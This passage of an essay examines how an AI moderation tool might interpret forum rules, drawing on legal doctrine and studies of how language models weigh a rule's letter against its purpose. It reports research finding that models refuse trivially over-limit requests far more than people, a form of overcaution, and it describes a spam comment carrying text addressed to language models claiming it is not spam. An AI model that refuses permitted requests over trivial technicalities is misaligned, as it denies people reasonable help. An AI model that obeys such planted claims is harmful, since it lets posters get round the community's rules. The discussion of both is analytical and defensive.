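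People can apply "no vehicles in the park" to a noisy car without asking what the rule is for. Fuller thinks they can do this only because the car would defeat any purpose the rule might have, such as keeping the park quiet or protecting people on foot. If people rely on purpose even when the words seem sufficient, they have no good reason to ignore it when the words are doubtful.

Fuller tests the idea on two men whom the police arrest in the railway station. One is a passenger waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, sitting upright and snoring gently. The other has brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but hasn't yet fallen asleep. The words of the law cover only the passenger. Fuller asks whether a judge who fined the man with the pillow and released the passenger would be unfaithful to the law, and he clearly expects the answer to be no.

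Releasing the passenger is easier to defend than fining the other man, who could truthfully say that he hadn't slept. The same problem would arise on the knitting forum if a pattern seller got a friend to post the link to her shop. That isn't *self*-promotion, though it does the same harm. An enforcer that removed the post would serve the rule's purpose, but a member who had read the rule carefully would have had no warning.

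Abonizio and colleagues' fieldwork partly supports a purposive approach. They concluded that a shared purpose, rather than rigid rule-following, makes a community healthy. But they also found that members and moderators disagreed about what their community was for.

A rule can also have more than one purpose, and an enforcer that is free to pick among them can reach whichever verdict it likes. If "No self-promotion" exists to keep out commerce, Dana's link can stay, but if it exists to spare two volunteers from judging whose links deserve attention, every such link has to go, including hers.

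Fuller's treatment of the noisy car suggests a way to limit that freedom. The enforcer can list the rule's plausible purposes and check whether they all lead to the same verdict. If they do, it doesn't need to choose between them. Otherwise, it can't decide the case by purpose until somebody in the community explains what the rule is for.

### What moderators actually enforce

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries, contrasted rules on paper ("rules-in-form") with the rules people follow in practice ("rules-in-use"). *Concluding thoughts* quotes her definition of "working rules" as those that participants would refer to if fellow participants asked them to explain and justify their actions. It prefers that term because the contrast between paper and practice has misled some scholars into assuming that written rules have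 no effect. People often justify what they do by citing a written rule, which makes it a working rule too. Cole (2017), in *Laws, norms, and the Institutional Analysis and Development framework*, counts rules-in-use among the parts of Ostrom's theory that still need development.

The enacted norm is the rule a community follows in practice. On the knitting forum, it forbids links to members' shops but lets members answer a question by linking to a free tool they made. Dana's reply is therefore allowed.

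Members write posts with moderators' likely response in mind, and they predict that response largely from what moderators have done before. An enforcer that suddenly applied the sidebar literally would defeat those expectations and, in effect, impose a new rule that nobody had adopted. On this argument, the enforcer should follow the enacted norm because its job is to apply the community's rule, not to change it.

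According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), lawyers work out what a rule from a decided case means by looking at the facts of that case and of others that courts analysed similarly. An enforcer could likewise learn more about "self-promotion" from the nine replies that stayed up than from the phrase itself.

If the rule is simply whatever the moderators do, they can never misapply it. Yet members often complain about misapplied rules, and moderators sometimes agree and restore the post. Ostrom's definition avoids this problem because it covers only what people would openly defend to one another. A moderator who can't justify a removal to the other members has therefore departed from the norm rather than changed it.

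### Changing the facts

Changing one fact about Dana's case at a time makes the differences between the readings clearer. In the newcomer's case below, the moderators usually remove links to free tools posted by people who joined that week. In the friend's case, they had removed every link to a member's free tool until last week, when they left one up for a friend.

| Case | Words | Authors' intention | Purpose | Enacted norm |
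|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana links to her free calculator | Breaks the rule | Probably allowed | Allowed, if the aim is useful threads | Allowed |
| The calculator costs $5 | Breaks the rule | Probably breaks it | Probably breaks it | Breaks the rule |
| The author joined today | Breaks the rule | Allowed, unless she came to advertise | Allowed, if the link answers the question | Probably breaks it |
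| Moderators let a friend do it last week | Breaks the rule | Probably allowed | Allowed, if the aim is useful threads | Depends on why they let the friend do it |

Charging $5 makes no difference under the textual reading, because linking to your own calculator is self-promotion whether or not you charge for it. Anyone who thinks the price should matter is relying on something besides the rule's words. The paid tool therefore supports the other three readings over the textual one, but it doesn't help us choose among them, because all three now favour removal.

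The newcomer's case counts against the enacted norm. Dana and the newcomer wrote the same reply, but the norm removes only the newcomer's, based on a distinction the sidebar doesn't mention. A textual reading removes both replies and a purposive reading keeps both, so each treats the two members equally. The moderators might answer that people who arrive with a link ready are usually sellers. A new account would then be evidence of the author's motive, which could justify looking more closely before deciding, but not removing a reply that plainly answers the question.

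The friend's case most clearly favours following the rule's words, because they apply to friends and strangers alike. An enforcer that follows the enacted norm instead has to know why the moderators left the friend's link up. If they would tell the forum "we've decided free tools are fine in replies", they have changed the norm, and Dana should benefit too. If their real reason was "she's a friend of ours", which they couldn't defend to the other members, then by Ostrom's definition they did her a favour and the norm hasn't changed.

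### When past decisions are wrong

Asking what moderators could justify openly will expose a blatant favour, but not a bias that they hide or haven't noticed. A moderator who distrusts newcomers will sincerely cite "No self-promotion" each time she removes one of their links. Abonizio and colleagues saw cases in which two moderators with the same evidence reached different conclusions depending on their standing in the community. A record of removals shows which moderator acted, but not whether the other would have agreed.

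A difference in removal rates doesn't prove bias either. Suppose the knitting moderators removed 40 of the last 50 links from newcomers and only 5 of the last 50 from regulars. Suppose also that 38 of the newcomers' links and 2 of the regulars' were adverts, and the moderators removed all of those. Among the remaining links, which all answered somebody's question, they removed 2 of 12 from newcomers and 3 of 48 from regulars, a difference that could easily be chance. Removing 9 of the newcomers' 12 useful links would be much harder to explain without a bias or an unwritten rule about new accounts.

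The posts that stayed up are even harder to interpret. The nine links to free tools may have stayed up because the moderators liked them, or because nobody reported them and the moderators never looked. A post that a moderator explicitly approved is much better evidence than one that merely stayed up.

Automation makes these mistakes matter more. A moderator who plays favourites affects only the posts she handles, but an enforcer that has learned from her decisions will apply the same preference to every post. It is safer to treat past decisions as evidence of the rule than as the rule itself, because moderators can then disown the mistaken ones. The written rule remains useful even if moderators rarely apply it literally, because a member can point to it when a decision looks unfair.

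While the readings conflict, an enforcer could follow the argument from notice by automatically removing a post only if the rule's words cover it and neither the rule's purpose nor past practice gives a reason to keep it. Dana's reply would then go to a moderator instead of disappearing. So would the shop link that the seller's friend posted, because the rule's words don't cover it. This would give moderators more work, and on a forum with many such cases they might prefer to rewrite the rule.

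### What models do when letter and purpose conflict

DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) tested how willing models are to bend a policy in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*. They wrote ten scenarios, each with a simple policy and a request that violated it, and varied the violation over six levels. In one, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake has said not to pay more than $10, and the price of the cheapest flour ranges from $10.01 to $25. They put the scenarios to 303 Americans in December 2024 and to 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including GPT-4o, o1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick.

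People were more lenient about smaller violations. At one cent over the limit, 92.3% bought the flour. For a pizza chain that delivers within ten miles, 90.6% refused an order from 15 miles beyond the boundary, but 59.6% accepted one from a hundredth of a mile beyond it. The models mostly refused in all these cases. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 combinations of scenario and level. They did so in 58 combinations for Anthropic's models, 55 for Meta's and 48 for Google's, which were the most flexible.

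Asking for a different style of reasoning didn't help much. When DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues told GPT-4o to judge by consequences, it still refused to buy the flour at $10.01 because the friend might be upset.

Those results suggest that an AI enforcer would remove Dana's link. But the participants had to say what they would do, not whether the policy covered the case. Someone may agree that flour at $10.01 is over the limit and buy it anyway. Moderation software is usually set up to have the model judge only whether a post breaks the rule. Unless the model is also prompted to decide whether to make an exception, it can't make one, even if it otherwise would have.

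Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, asked directly whether somebody had broken a rule. In one scenario, a rule forbids shoes in an apartment to keep the floor clean. Someone who walks in wearing brand-new shoes breaks the letter of the rule but not its purpose, while someone who walks in barefoot with filthy feet violates its purpose but not its letter. In the first of five experiments, 115 people and four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2, with 240 runs each) rated such cases on a seven-point scale. Some of the scenarios were newly written so that the models couldn't have seen them in training.

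Both the letter and the purpose of a rule affected how people and all four models answered. In the new stories, breaking the letter raised people's ratings by 2.78 points and the models' by 2.62 to 3.54. Breaking the purpose raised the models' ratings by 2.43 to 3.19. So these models were not purely textualist, and the letter's effect on their ratings was close to its effect on people's.

The models differed a good deal when only the letter was broken, as in Dana's case. In another of the experiments, Claude 3 Opus found a violation in 89% of such cases when prompted to answer quickly and 98% when prompted to reflect, compared with 54% and 70% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. When only the purpose was broken, Claude found a violation about a fifth of the time and Gemini nearly half the time. Gemini's greater flexibility fits what DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues found with later models from the same company.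 A forum that switches from one company's model to another's may therefore get different decisions about free calculators without changing its rule.

Newer models still respond to both. In August 2026, Nunes and colleagues revised their work to include GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B, and varied how much each model reasoned before answering. The amount of reasoning made no detectable difference for most of them, but Claude Sonnet 5 became less literal with more reasoning. Breaking the letter of a rule raised its share of "yes, broke the rule" answers by 79 percentage points at the lowest reasoning setting and 69 at the highest. In the earlier human study that supplied the stories, the increase was 48 points for people who had to answer within four seconds and 66 for people who had to wait fifteen seconds. Sonnet 5 at its highest setting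 therefore gave the letter about as much weight as the people who had to wait.

Both studies tested GPT-4o, which looked rigid in one and fairly human in the other. The studies used different questions, but they also presented rules differently. Nunes and colleagues' stories state what the rule is for, while the scenarios in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* state only the policy, as "No self-promotion" does. This difference may explain the results, but that is a guess because neither team varied it alone. Moderators can still easily act on this guess by adding a sentence to the rule saying what it is meant to prevent.

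They can also write down the exceptions they already recognise. "Free tools are fine if they answer a question" would add only one line to the sidebar. *ContextAdapt* (2026) tested models on professional rules with documented exceptions. In 3.5% of the relevant responses, the models failed to apply an exception that fitted, and in 1.3% they applied one that didn't. Models did far worse with the flour, where they had to come up with the exception themselves.

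Explanations can also help in training. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues measured the average gap between a model's refusal rate and people's, which was 42.6 percentage points for GPT-4o. Training on 303 yes-or-no answers from people reduced it to 29.3, and training on 50 answers with the person's reasons reduced it to 15.9. The improvement partly carried over to scenarios outside the training data. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain answers cut the gap more, from 37.4 points to 16.2, while answers with reasons cut it to 21.9. All the answers came from ordinary Americans, so a forum that wants a model to follow its own norm would have to collect its own moderators' decisions.

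Those decisions would include any favours. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied whether the lower court had followed precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, whereas sympathy had swayed the human judges a little. In an April 2026 lecture, described in UChicago Law's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Eric Posner compared such models to law students, who also apply the law rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want law students as judges. On the knitting forum, this rigidity would help in one way, because the model wouldn't leave a link up as a favour to its author. But if its prompt listed the friend's link as a precedent, the model might well follow it.

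A model that follows a rule's wording must also get the words' ordinary meaning right. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested models on yes-or-no questions about the ordinary meaning of legal language and found at best a moderate correlation between their answers and human judgments. Larger models trained to follow instructions did best, but even GPT-4 could give unstable answers. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that state-of-the-art models' answers depend less on how the question is framed, though they are still sometimes implausible.

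*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises a more basic problem. An American judge who asked ChatGPT what "landscaping" means was assuming that there was one correct answer. If knitters are evenly split on whether Dana promoted herself, a single verdict hides the split, and asking the model again may not reveal it. In Nunes and colleagues' first experiment, the ratings from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus varied only about half as much as people's, even though the team had tuned the models' randomness to match human variation as closely as it could.

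## When the enforcer should defer to the community's own reading

The AI enforcer has to leave Dana's reply up or take it down, even if knitters are evenly split on whether she promoted herself. It could use its own best reading of "No self-promotion" or the forum's. Interpretive deference means adopting the community's own reading of its rule when several readings are reasonable. This rule could reasonably cover only adverts, or every link to a member's own work. If the moderators have said it covers only adverts, a deferential enforcer leaves Dana's link up, even if it would have read the rule more strictly itself.

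Obeying moderators goes further than deferring to their reading of a rule. Suppose the moderators no longer want posts about crochet and tell the enforcer to treat questions about crochet hooks as self-promotion. An obedient enforcer would remove the questions, but a deferential one would leave them up because no English speaker could read the rule against self-promotion that way. The moderators may ban crochet, but they have to write "No crochet" in the sidebar first. This takes a minute and lets members read the ban, argue about it or leave before they lose any posts.

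An enforcer could also try to stay neutral by reporting that the rule has two reasonable readings without saying which is right. This works well if a moderator is there to read the report. Until one arrives, the software has to either show the post or hide it, so it still acts on one of the readings. If it hides doubtful posts until someone approves them, it applies the strict reading in the meantime.

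### The argument from knowledge, authority and exit

When a rule has several reasonable readings, the enforcer should use the community's. Moderators usually know why they wrote a rule and what has happened since. The knitting moderators remember the pattern sellers of 2021, but a model given only the rule's wording has no record of them. Members also joined knowing who ran the forum, which gives the moderators some standing to decide what its rules mean. If they decide badly, the damage is limited to one forum, and members who object can post elsewhere.

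Moderators' knowledge of their community makes their reading good evidence of what a rule already means, but only when its meaning on the question is settled. The photography moderators of 2015 had no view about generated pictures, so somebody has to decide now how the rule applies to them, and the case for letting moderators decide rests on their authority. Members' freedom to leave limits the harm when moderators are wrong, but it gives no reason to think their reading is right.

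Scale is another reason to defer. A moderator who misreads a rule affects one community, but the same model may serve thousands. If it applies its own idea of self-promotion to all of them, forums that meant different things end up with the same rule, in effect written by the company that trained the model. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues similarly that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

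### How courts treat an agency's reading of its own rule

American judges face a similar choice when a government agency writes a regulation and then tells people what it means. In *Auer v. Robbins* (1997), police sergeants in St Louis claimed overtime pay in a case that depended on a Labor Department regulation. The Supreme Court accepted the department's reading because it wasn't plainly wrong or inconsistent with the text. Antonin Scalia wrote the opinion but later turned against such deference.

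The Supreme Court set out the limits of this deference in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019). James Kisor, a Vietnam War veteran, applied for disability benefits for post-traumatic stress disorder in 1982, and the Department of Veterans Affairs refused. When he asked it to reopen the case in 2006, it agreed that he had the disorder but paid him only from the date of that request. Its regulation allowed earlier payment if it found service records that it hadn't considered the first time, provided they were "relevant". Kisor had two such records, which confirmed that he had taken part in a military operation. The department said they weren't relevant because it had refused him for lack of a diagnosis and had never doubted that he fought. An appeals court thought both readings of "relevant" were reasonable and deferred to the department.

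The justices kept the doctrine but sent the case back. They thought the appeals court had called the regulation ambiguous too quickly, and had then assumed it should defer to any reasonable reading by the department.

Justice Elena Kagan, writing on this point for four of the nine justices, gave reasons for deferring to an agency's reading of its own rules that fit a forum fairly well. The agency that wrote a rule is better placed to reconstruct its original meaning. Resolving an ambiguity often takes a judgment about policy, which agencies are better at than courts. An agency can also settle the meaning consistently, while separate lawsuits might produce several answers. Moderators likewise remember what they meant and know what their forum can put up with. Their answer can also stay the same when the forum switches to another company's model.

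Five justices agreed on the limits. Before deferring, a judge has to study the regulation's text, structure, history and purpose, and may defer only if it is still genuinely ambiguous. One of Kagan's examples is an airport rule that liquids, gels and aerosols in hand luggage must go in small containers. A judge might defer to the security agency on whether a traveller's truffle pâté is a gel, but not if the agency said a sandwich was one. An AI enforcer should study a community's rule just as carefully before deferring to the moderators. If it calls every short rule ambiguous, it will accept almost anything they tell it.

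The agency's reading must also be its official position. In Kisor's case, the reading came from a single administrative judge acting for an appeals board. On a forum, a remark by one of six moderators in a thread at midnight shouldn't bind the enforcer the way a note from the whole team would.

For the enforcer to defer, the subject must also fall within the moderators' expertise. The moderators of a knitting forum know better than any model what counts as an advert there. But if they also have a rule against "illegal pattern sharing", applying it may depend on copyright law, which they probably understand no better than the model does.

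Finally, the reading has to reflect "fair and considered judgment". Judges don't defer to a position an agency adopted because it was convenient in a lawsuit, or to a new reading that takes people unfairly by surprise. Courts still give a reading that fails these tests as much weight as it has "power to persuade", according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's (2019) summary of the decision. An enforcer could likewise weigh a moderator's doubtful explanation along with the rule's wording and past decisions instead of treating it as final.

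Most forums lack two of the safeguards that made this deference acceptable to the Supreme Court. An agency can punish people only under a regulation that the public had a chance to comment on, and judges keep the final say over what the regulation means. Moderators can write a rule without asking anybody, and the enforcer isn't an independent judge, since the moderators or the platform switched it on and can switch it off. But Dana stands to lose only a link, whereas Kisor stood to lose more than two decades of benefits, so it would be absurd to require a public consultation before two volunteers may say what "self-promotion" means.

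Kisor also argued that deference rewards agencies for writing vague rules and filling in the meaning later, but the Court saw no real evidence of that. The worry is more plausible for moderators, who can write "be civil" quickly and face few consequences for its vagueness if the enforcer accepts any reasonable interpretation they give it. But small communities have honest reasons to prefer general rules, and an enforcer that refused to defer would fill in the meaning itself without making those rules clearer.

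In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ended a separate practice of deferring to agencies' readings of statutes, which Congress writes, but it did not overrule *Kisor*. By the same distinction, moderators have a claim to interpret the rules they wrote but no similar claim to interpret the platform's policy.

### How courts treat private clubs

A subreddit is more like a private club than a government department. US courts are generally reluctant to reinterpret the internal rules of private associations, and they step in mainly when an association breaks the law, ignores its own written rules, acts in bad faith or denies a member basic fairness.

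In 1976 Charles Finley, who owned the Oakland baseball club, sold three star players to Boston and New York for $3.5 million. Baseball's commissioner, Bowie Kuhn, cancelled the sales under a power to prevent conduct "not in the best interests of baseball". Finley objected that clubs had sold players for cash for decades. A federal appeals court upheld Kuhn's decision in 1978. It let him judge what was good for baseball because the clubs had agreed to give him that power and he had acted in good faith after investigating.

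"The best interests of baseball" is about as vague as any rule in a sidebar, so the case shows how far deference to a private body can go. But the owners had signed a written agreement that made Kuhn the judge of their disputes. Someone who comments on a post they saw on the site's front page has agreed to much less. Courts also defer less when members can't easily leave, as may be the case with a trade union or a doctors' society that controls access to hospitals.

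### When the moderators' reading should not win

Moderators usually speak for the community, but they are not the community itself, and on most forums nobody elected them. Some inherited a forum from people who left years ago, so they know its history no better than a long-standing member does. Abonizio and colleagues found that members and moderators disagreed about what their community was for, which is the kind of disagreement that produces two readings of one rule.

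Suppose the knitting forum's members voted in 2023 to allow links to free tools, and a new head moderator now tells the enforcer that "No self-promotion" covers every link. The wording allows that reading, but the enforcer should keep to the members' reading until the forum openly changes it. If there is no record of how the community reads a rule, the moderators' reading is the best available stand-in. An enforcer can't survey the members about each post, and upvotes measure whether people liked a link, not whether they think the rule permits it.

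Leaving a subreddit of 800 birdwatchers is easy, since unhappy members can start another that afternoon. It's much harder to leave the only forum for a city or a rare disease. Anyone can open a rival to a subreddit with 20 million members, but they can't bring those members along, and a mistake that affects that many people is hardly local. OpenAI relies on a similar premise, that people can go elsewhere, in its *Model Spec* (2025), the published description of how its models should behave. The company gives software developers broad latitude, trusting that those who impose overly restrictive rules will be "less competitive in an open market". That reasoning is also weak where people have only one place to go.

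An AI enforcer shouldn't favor its own reading of a rule just because a community is large, since a subreddit's size doesn't improve the model's knowledge of its history. But a bad reading does more harm when members can't easily leave, so the enforcer should require more of the moderators before deferring to them. For example, it could require that the whole team has agreed on the reading and published it where members can find it.

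An enforcer should defer to what the moderators say a rule means, but not to selective enforcement, because a meaning has to apply to everyone. If they tell the enforcer that free tools are fine, it should leave up free tools from strangers as well as from their friends. "Links are fine when Priya posts them" isn't a reading of "No self-promotion." An AI enforcer can improve on the moderators' own enforcement here, since moderators who have to state a reading in advance will find it harder to bend it for a friend. They can still overrule the enforcer by hand whenever the friend posts, but that would leave a record of reversals.

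The timing of a reading can matter as much as its content. Say Dana posts her link to a free calculator on Monday, argues with a moderator about wool on Tuesday, and learns on Wednesday that self-promotion now includes free calculators. Nine earlier links to free tools stayed up, so she had good reason to think hers was allowed. The new reading is the unfair surprise the Supreme Court had in mind, and it also looks like a convenient position taken to win an argument.

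But an enforcer can't reject every reading that comes after the post. When somebody uploads the first AI-generated picture to the photography subreddit, the moderators can only decide afterwards what "credit the photographer" requires. No earlier practice misled the poster. A sensible compromise is for the enforcer to use the late reading to decide whether the post stays up, but not to count the post as an offence. The poster may lose the picture or have to add a credit, but isn't banned for breaking a rule whose meaning nobody had settled. Where the new reading reverses an established practice, as in Dana's case, the enforcer should apply it only to later posts.

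### What developers tell their models about instructions

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) in January 2026 and uses it in training Claude. The document compares an operator, a company or person who builds something on Claude, to a relatively trusted employer. Claude should follow an operator's unusual instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, even if the operator hasn't given one. For example, an airline might tell its customer-service assistant not to discuss the weather. The instruction looks odd in isolation, but a new employee would guess that the airline doesn't want to seem to be predicting delays.

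This passage doesn't cover volunteers' sidebar rules, so applying it to them is an inference. Suppose a subreddit has the rule "No thank-you comments". By ordinary standards of politeness, these are among the last comments a moderator should remove, but Chandrasekharan and colleagues found subreddits whose moderators did remove them. A new moderator would probably guess that they clutter the threads and remove them without demanding an explanation. If a volunteer forum's reasons count in the same way as a business's, Claude should do the same.

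An enforcer should give a community's rule less benefit of the doubt as the potential for harm grows. A forum for people with a chronic illness might ban "see a doctor" replies because its members hear that advice every day. An enforcer can apply that rule to most threads without hurting anyone. But when a member reports that half her face has gone numb, removing the reply that tells her to get help could seriously harm her. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to have more context before it follows instructions with a higher potential for harm. Here, that would mean passing the reply to a moderator and leaving it visible in the meantime.

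Claude's constitution says Claude should find the most plausible interpretation of what people want, reading instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally", and ask for clarification when the ambiguity is genuine. The same approach suits terse community rules, but an enforcer that may answer only "breaks the rule" or "doesn't break the rule" can't ask. Whoever sets it up would have to add a third answer, such as "unclear", and send those posts to the moderators along with the competing readings of the rule.

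OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to use good judgment when their instructions don't explicitly address a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged, with OpenAI's own rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'.

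The passages that Mowshowitz quotes warn against two opposite mistakes. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases their writers didn't anticipate. One that "privately decides" what somebody really wants substitutes its own judgment for theirs. OpenAI applies the same approach to instructions from developers. By inference, an enforcer may use the purpose of "No self-promotion" to understand the rule, but it shouldn't replace the rule with one it thinks the moderators would prefer. If the moderators have said that every link counts, it should remove Dana's link, however useful the calculator is.

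The new version also has a subsection on considering context carefully. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says it explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people intend. A moderation team's earlier decisions seem to be evidence of this kind, although the description doesn't mention using them this way.

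Neither company's scheme has an obvious place for volunteer moderators. If a moderation team builds its own bot on one of these models, its instructions carry the authority of a developer or operator. If a platform builds the tool, the platform has that authority, and the moderators' rule is only text in the platform's prompt. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Spec, the model should treat instructions in quoted text or structured data as information unless someone with authority has said to follow them. So the platform has to tell the model to apply the moderators' rule and to accept their explanation of it. If the platform only asks whether a post matches the rule's intent, without including what the moderators said they intended, the model has to work out the intent itself.

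The default also protects the community from its own members. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks for a yes-or-no verdict on whether a comment is spam. The comment advertises a cryptocurrency and includes a claim, addressed to language models, that it is definitely not spam. The correct answer is still yes. A knitter who ends her advert with "the mods already approved this" may be telling the truth, but her claim isn't the community's reading of the rule, so the enforcer should look for the approval somewhere the moderators control.

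In the 2025 version, OpenAI also says that a model must not take on goals of its own, including "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality." The company was thinking of models that report their users or act as vigilantes, but a moderation bot would be doing something similar on a small scale if it removed a lawful post because the model classed it as distasteful, when neither the community nor the platform forbids it.

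Both companies describe their aims, but their models don't always meet them, as Askell and Carlsmith concede about Claude. For OpenAI's models, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well a model follows the Spec. The Spec covers everything from honesty to style, so a high score wouldn't show that a model respects a subreddit's reading of its rules.

### Whether models set their own standards aside

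To defer, a model must apply the community's standard when its own would give a different answer. Wikipedia's volunteer editors have a policy that articles must keep a neutral point of view, and they rewrite sentences that break it. In an early test of whether models can apply such a standard, *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze et al., 2024) had language models detect edits that were biased under this policy and then correct them.

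The models detected bias with 64% accuracy on a balanced set of edits, where guessing would have scored 50%. Some models flagged too many edits as biased and others too few. Ashkinaze and colleagues take this to suggest that each model applied its own prior idea of neutrality. It's also possible that the models agreed fairly well about which edits were worse and differed only in how bad an edit had to be before they flagged it. Either way, whether an editor's sentence gets flagged would depend on the choice of model.

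Ignorance of the policy probably doesn't explain the low score. Wikipedia's rules and its editors' arguments about them are public, and language models train on large amounts of such text. A knitting forum's rules are far more obscure. The editors' decisions were an imperfect standard, though, because each change shows only how one editor applied the policy, and another might have left the sentence alone.

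The models did better at correcting biased text. They removed 79% of the words that editors had removed, but they also made many changes that the editors hadn't, including grammar fixes unrelated to neutrality. When the team showed both versions to paid crowdworkers, 70% judged the model's rewrite more neutral and 61% judged it more fluent.

The public liked the models' edits more than the editors' own, but the models departed from what editors do. The enforcer should defer to the editors because the policy is theirs, even though someone who wanted the most neutral-sounding sentence might well prefer the model's version. In some cases the models applied the policy more thoroughly than the editors did, which suggests that they were following its wording and missing the norm that editors follow in practice. An editor who changes two words in somebody else's paragraph and leaves the rest alone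 may be showing a restraint that other editors value and outsiders don't notice.

Those models are now more than two years old, and later work suggests that models hold more firmly to the rules they are given. In experiments by DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues, models refused to pay one cent too much for flour, putting the supplied policy ahead of what most people thought sensible. But the policy told the models to hold back, which a generally cautious model would do anyway, so the result can't show whether they were following the policy or just being careful.

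A lenient rule can show whether an enforcer is applying the community's rule or a general standard of civility. In the "conflict-resolution" channel of the Discord server about UFOs, members may call each other names. If someone writes "you're an idiot, and that's a balloon", an enforcer that applies the channel's rule leaves the message up, and one that applies the general standard removes it. A reversed rule would be an even harder test. A comedy server might have a channel where members may post only insults and moderators remove compliments. An enforcer would then have to take down "lovely photo!" and keep "my cat has better taste", contrary to what it has learned about polite conversation. A rule that is merely unfamiliar, such as a requirement that every title name a vegetable, tests something else, because it doesn't conflict with a standard the model has already learned. The rule-change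 test for auditing an enforcer also works by changing the rule while keeping the post fixed.

*ContextAdapt* (2026) offers some indirect evidence on leniency, since an exception usually permits what a rule would otherwise forbid. Models rarely missed a documented exception that applied, which is encouraging for forums that write down what they permit. But permission to call someone an idiot requires a model to tolerate something it would normally discourage, which exceptions to professional rules rarely do.

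Training may make AI enforcers worse at following lenient rules than strict ones. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be more careful with instructions that unlock behaviour it would normally avoid than with instructions to be more conservative. This guidance concerns Claude's own behaviour, and leaving up someone else's insult is different from insulting someone. But if the caution carries over to enforcement, a community that bans thank-you comments will get a more faithful enforcer than one that allows rough talk. Moderators of the more lenient community could also take longer to notice the problem, because each wrongly removed insult would look like an ordinary removal. They can reduce the risk by stating the permission outright ("name-calling is allowed in this channel"), explaining its purpose, and asking the model only whether the post breaks the rule, not whether it is acceptable.

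## When community rules and platform policy point different ways

Discord forbids harassment on every server, including those with channels where members may call each other names. An AI enforcer that interprets such a channel's rule correctly still has to work out how Discord's policy affects it.

### Four relations between the layers

A community rule is often stricter than platform policy on the same subject. Reddit forbids harassment and bullying, and a subreddit for bereaved people might forbid sarcasm as well. Members can obey both, so the two don't conflict. The enforcer should remove a sarcastic comment even though Reddit's policy allows it.

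Platform policy may also not address the subject of a community rule. Zorz reported that r/opensource barred AI projects in October 2026, but none of the eight sitewide rules in Reddit's 2024 content policy mentions such projects. An enforcer therefore can't use those eight rules to decide what counts as an AI project. They still give the ban some support, because the second begins "Abide by community rules". Someone who keeps posting AI projects to r/opensource is arguably breaking that sitewide rule too.

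Sometimes a community permits what the platform forbids. Suppose a Discord server for boxing fans has the rule "Street fights welcome, the bloodier the better". Discord (2025) tells users in its Community Guidelines not to share "any material depicting violence". A member who posts footage of a bloody street fight is following the server's rule but breaking Discord's policy.

Finally, a platform and a community may use the same word in different senses. Discord's guideline against harassment also covers evading a ban. Someone who returns under a new account to a server that banned her has broken that guideline, though few people would call it harassment if she is friendly to everyone there. "Spam" in the same Guidelines means unsolicited bulk messages, but on a small server it may mean posting one joke in two channels. Reddit uses the tag "NSFW" ("not safe for work") for sexual or graphic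 content, but a subreddit for people who are afraid of spiders might require it on every picture of a spider. An enforcer that knew only Reddit's sense of the tag would miss untagged pictures of spiders.

### What Reddit and Discord leave to communities

Reddit's user agreement for the United States and most other countries, effective September 2024, lets moderators create and enforce rules that "do not conflict with" the agreement, the content policy or the Moderator Code of Conduct. Reddit says it expects moderators, under the code, to "uphold Reddit's Content Policy" and to make "a concerted effort" to remove and report content that violates it. Moderators can therefore add rules and be stricter than Reddit, but they can't grant exemptions from its policies.

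Moderators hold this authority only as long as Reddit lets them. The company may overturn any moderator decision it believes is against its own interest or the Reddit community's, and may remove a moderator "for any reason or no reason". In practice, Reddit says, moderators take most community moderation actions without its involvement.

Discord's *How We Enforce Rules* describes a similar division, in which server owners and volunteer moderators define norms that "can go beyond the Discord Community Guidelines". This most naturally means that they can add to the Guidelines. Discord applies the Guidelines to every interaction on the platform, so a server can't opt out of them.

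Discord's requirements also depend on a server's settings. Discord holds servers open to the public to a higher standard. They may not host graphic violence or sexual content in public spaces, and they should be suitable for anyone aged 13 or over. An enforcer therefore has to know whether a server is open to the public before it can say what Discord forbids there.

Platform policy needs interpreting as much as a community's own rules do. Reddit asks users to follow "not just the letter of these rules, but the spirit as well", and Discord reserves the right to act against content that violates the spirit of its Guidelines when it encounters a new kind of harm.

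### A minimum or a guide to meaning

An enforcer could use platform policy in either of two ways when reading a community rule. It could treat the policy as a minimum, which overrides the rule only where following the rule would breach the policy and otherwise has no bearing on it. Or it could use the policy to interpret every community rule, so that "harassment" in a sidebar has the company's meaning unless the moderators have said otherwise.

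AI enforcers have decent reasons to use platform policy as a guide to what a community's rules mean. Moderators agreed not to make rules that conflict with it, so they probably meant to comply, much as American judges presume that a legislature meant to stay within the constitution. People who move between subreddits may expect a familiar word to keep its meaning. A new community has no past decisions to consult, so the company's definition may be the best one available.

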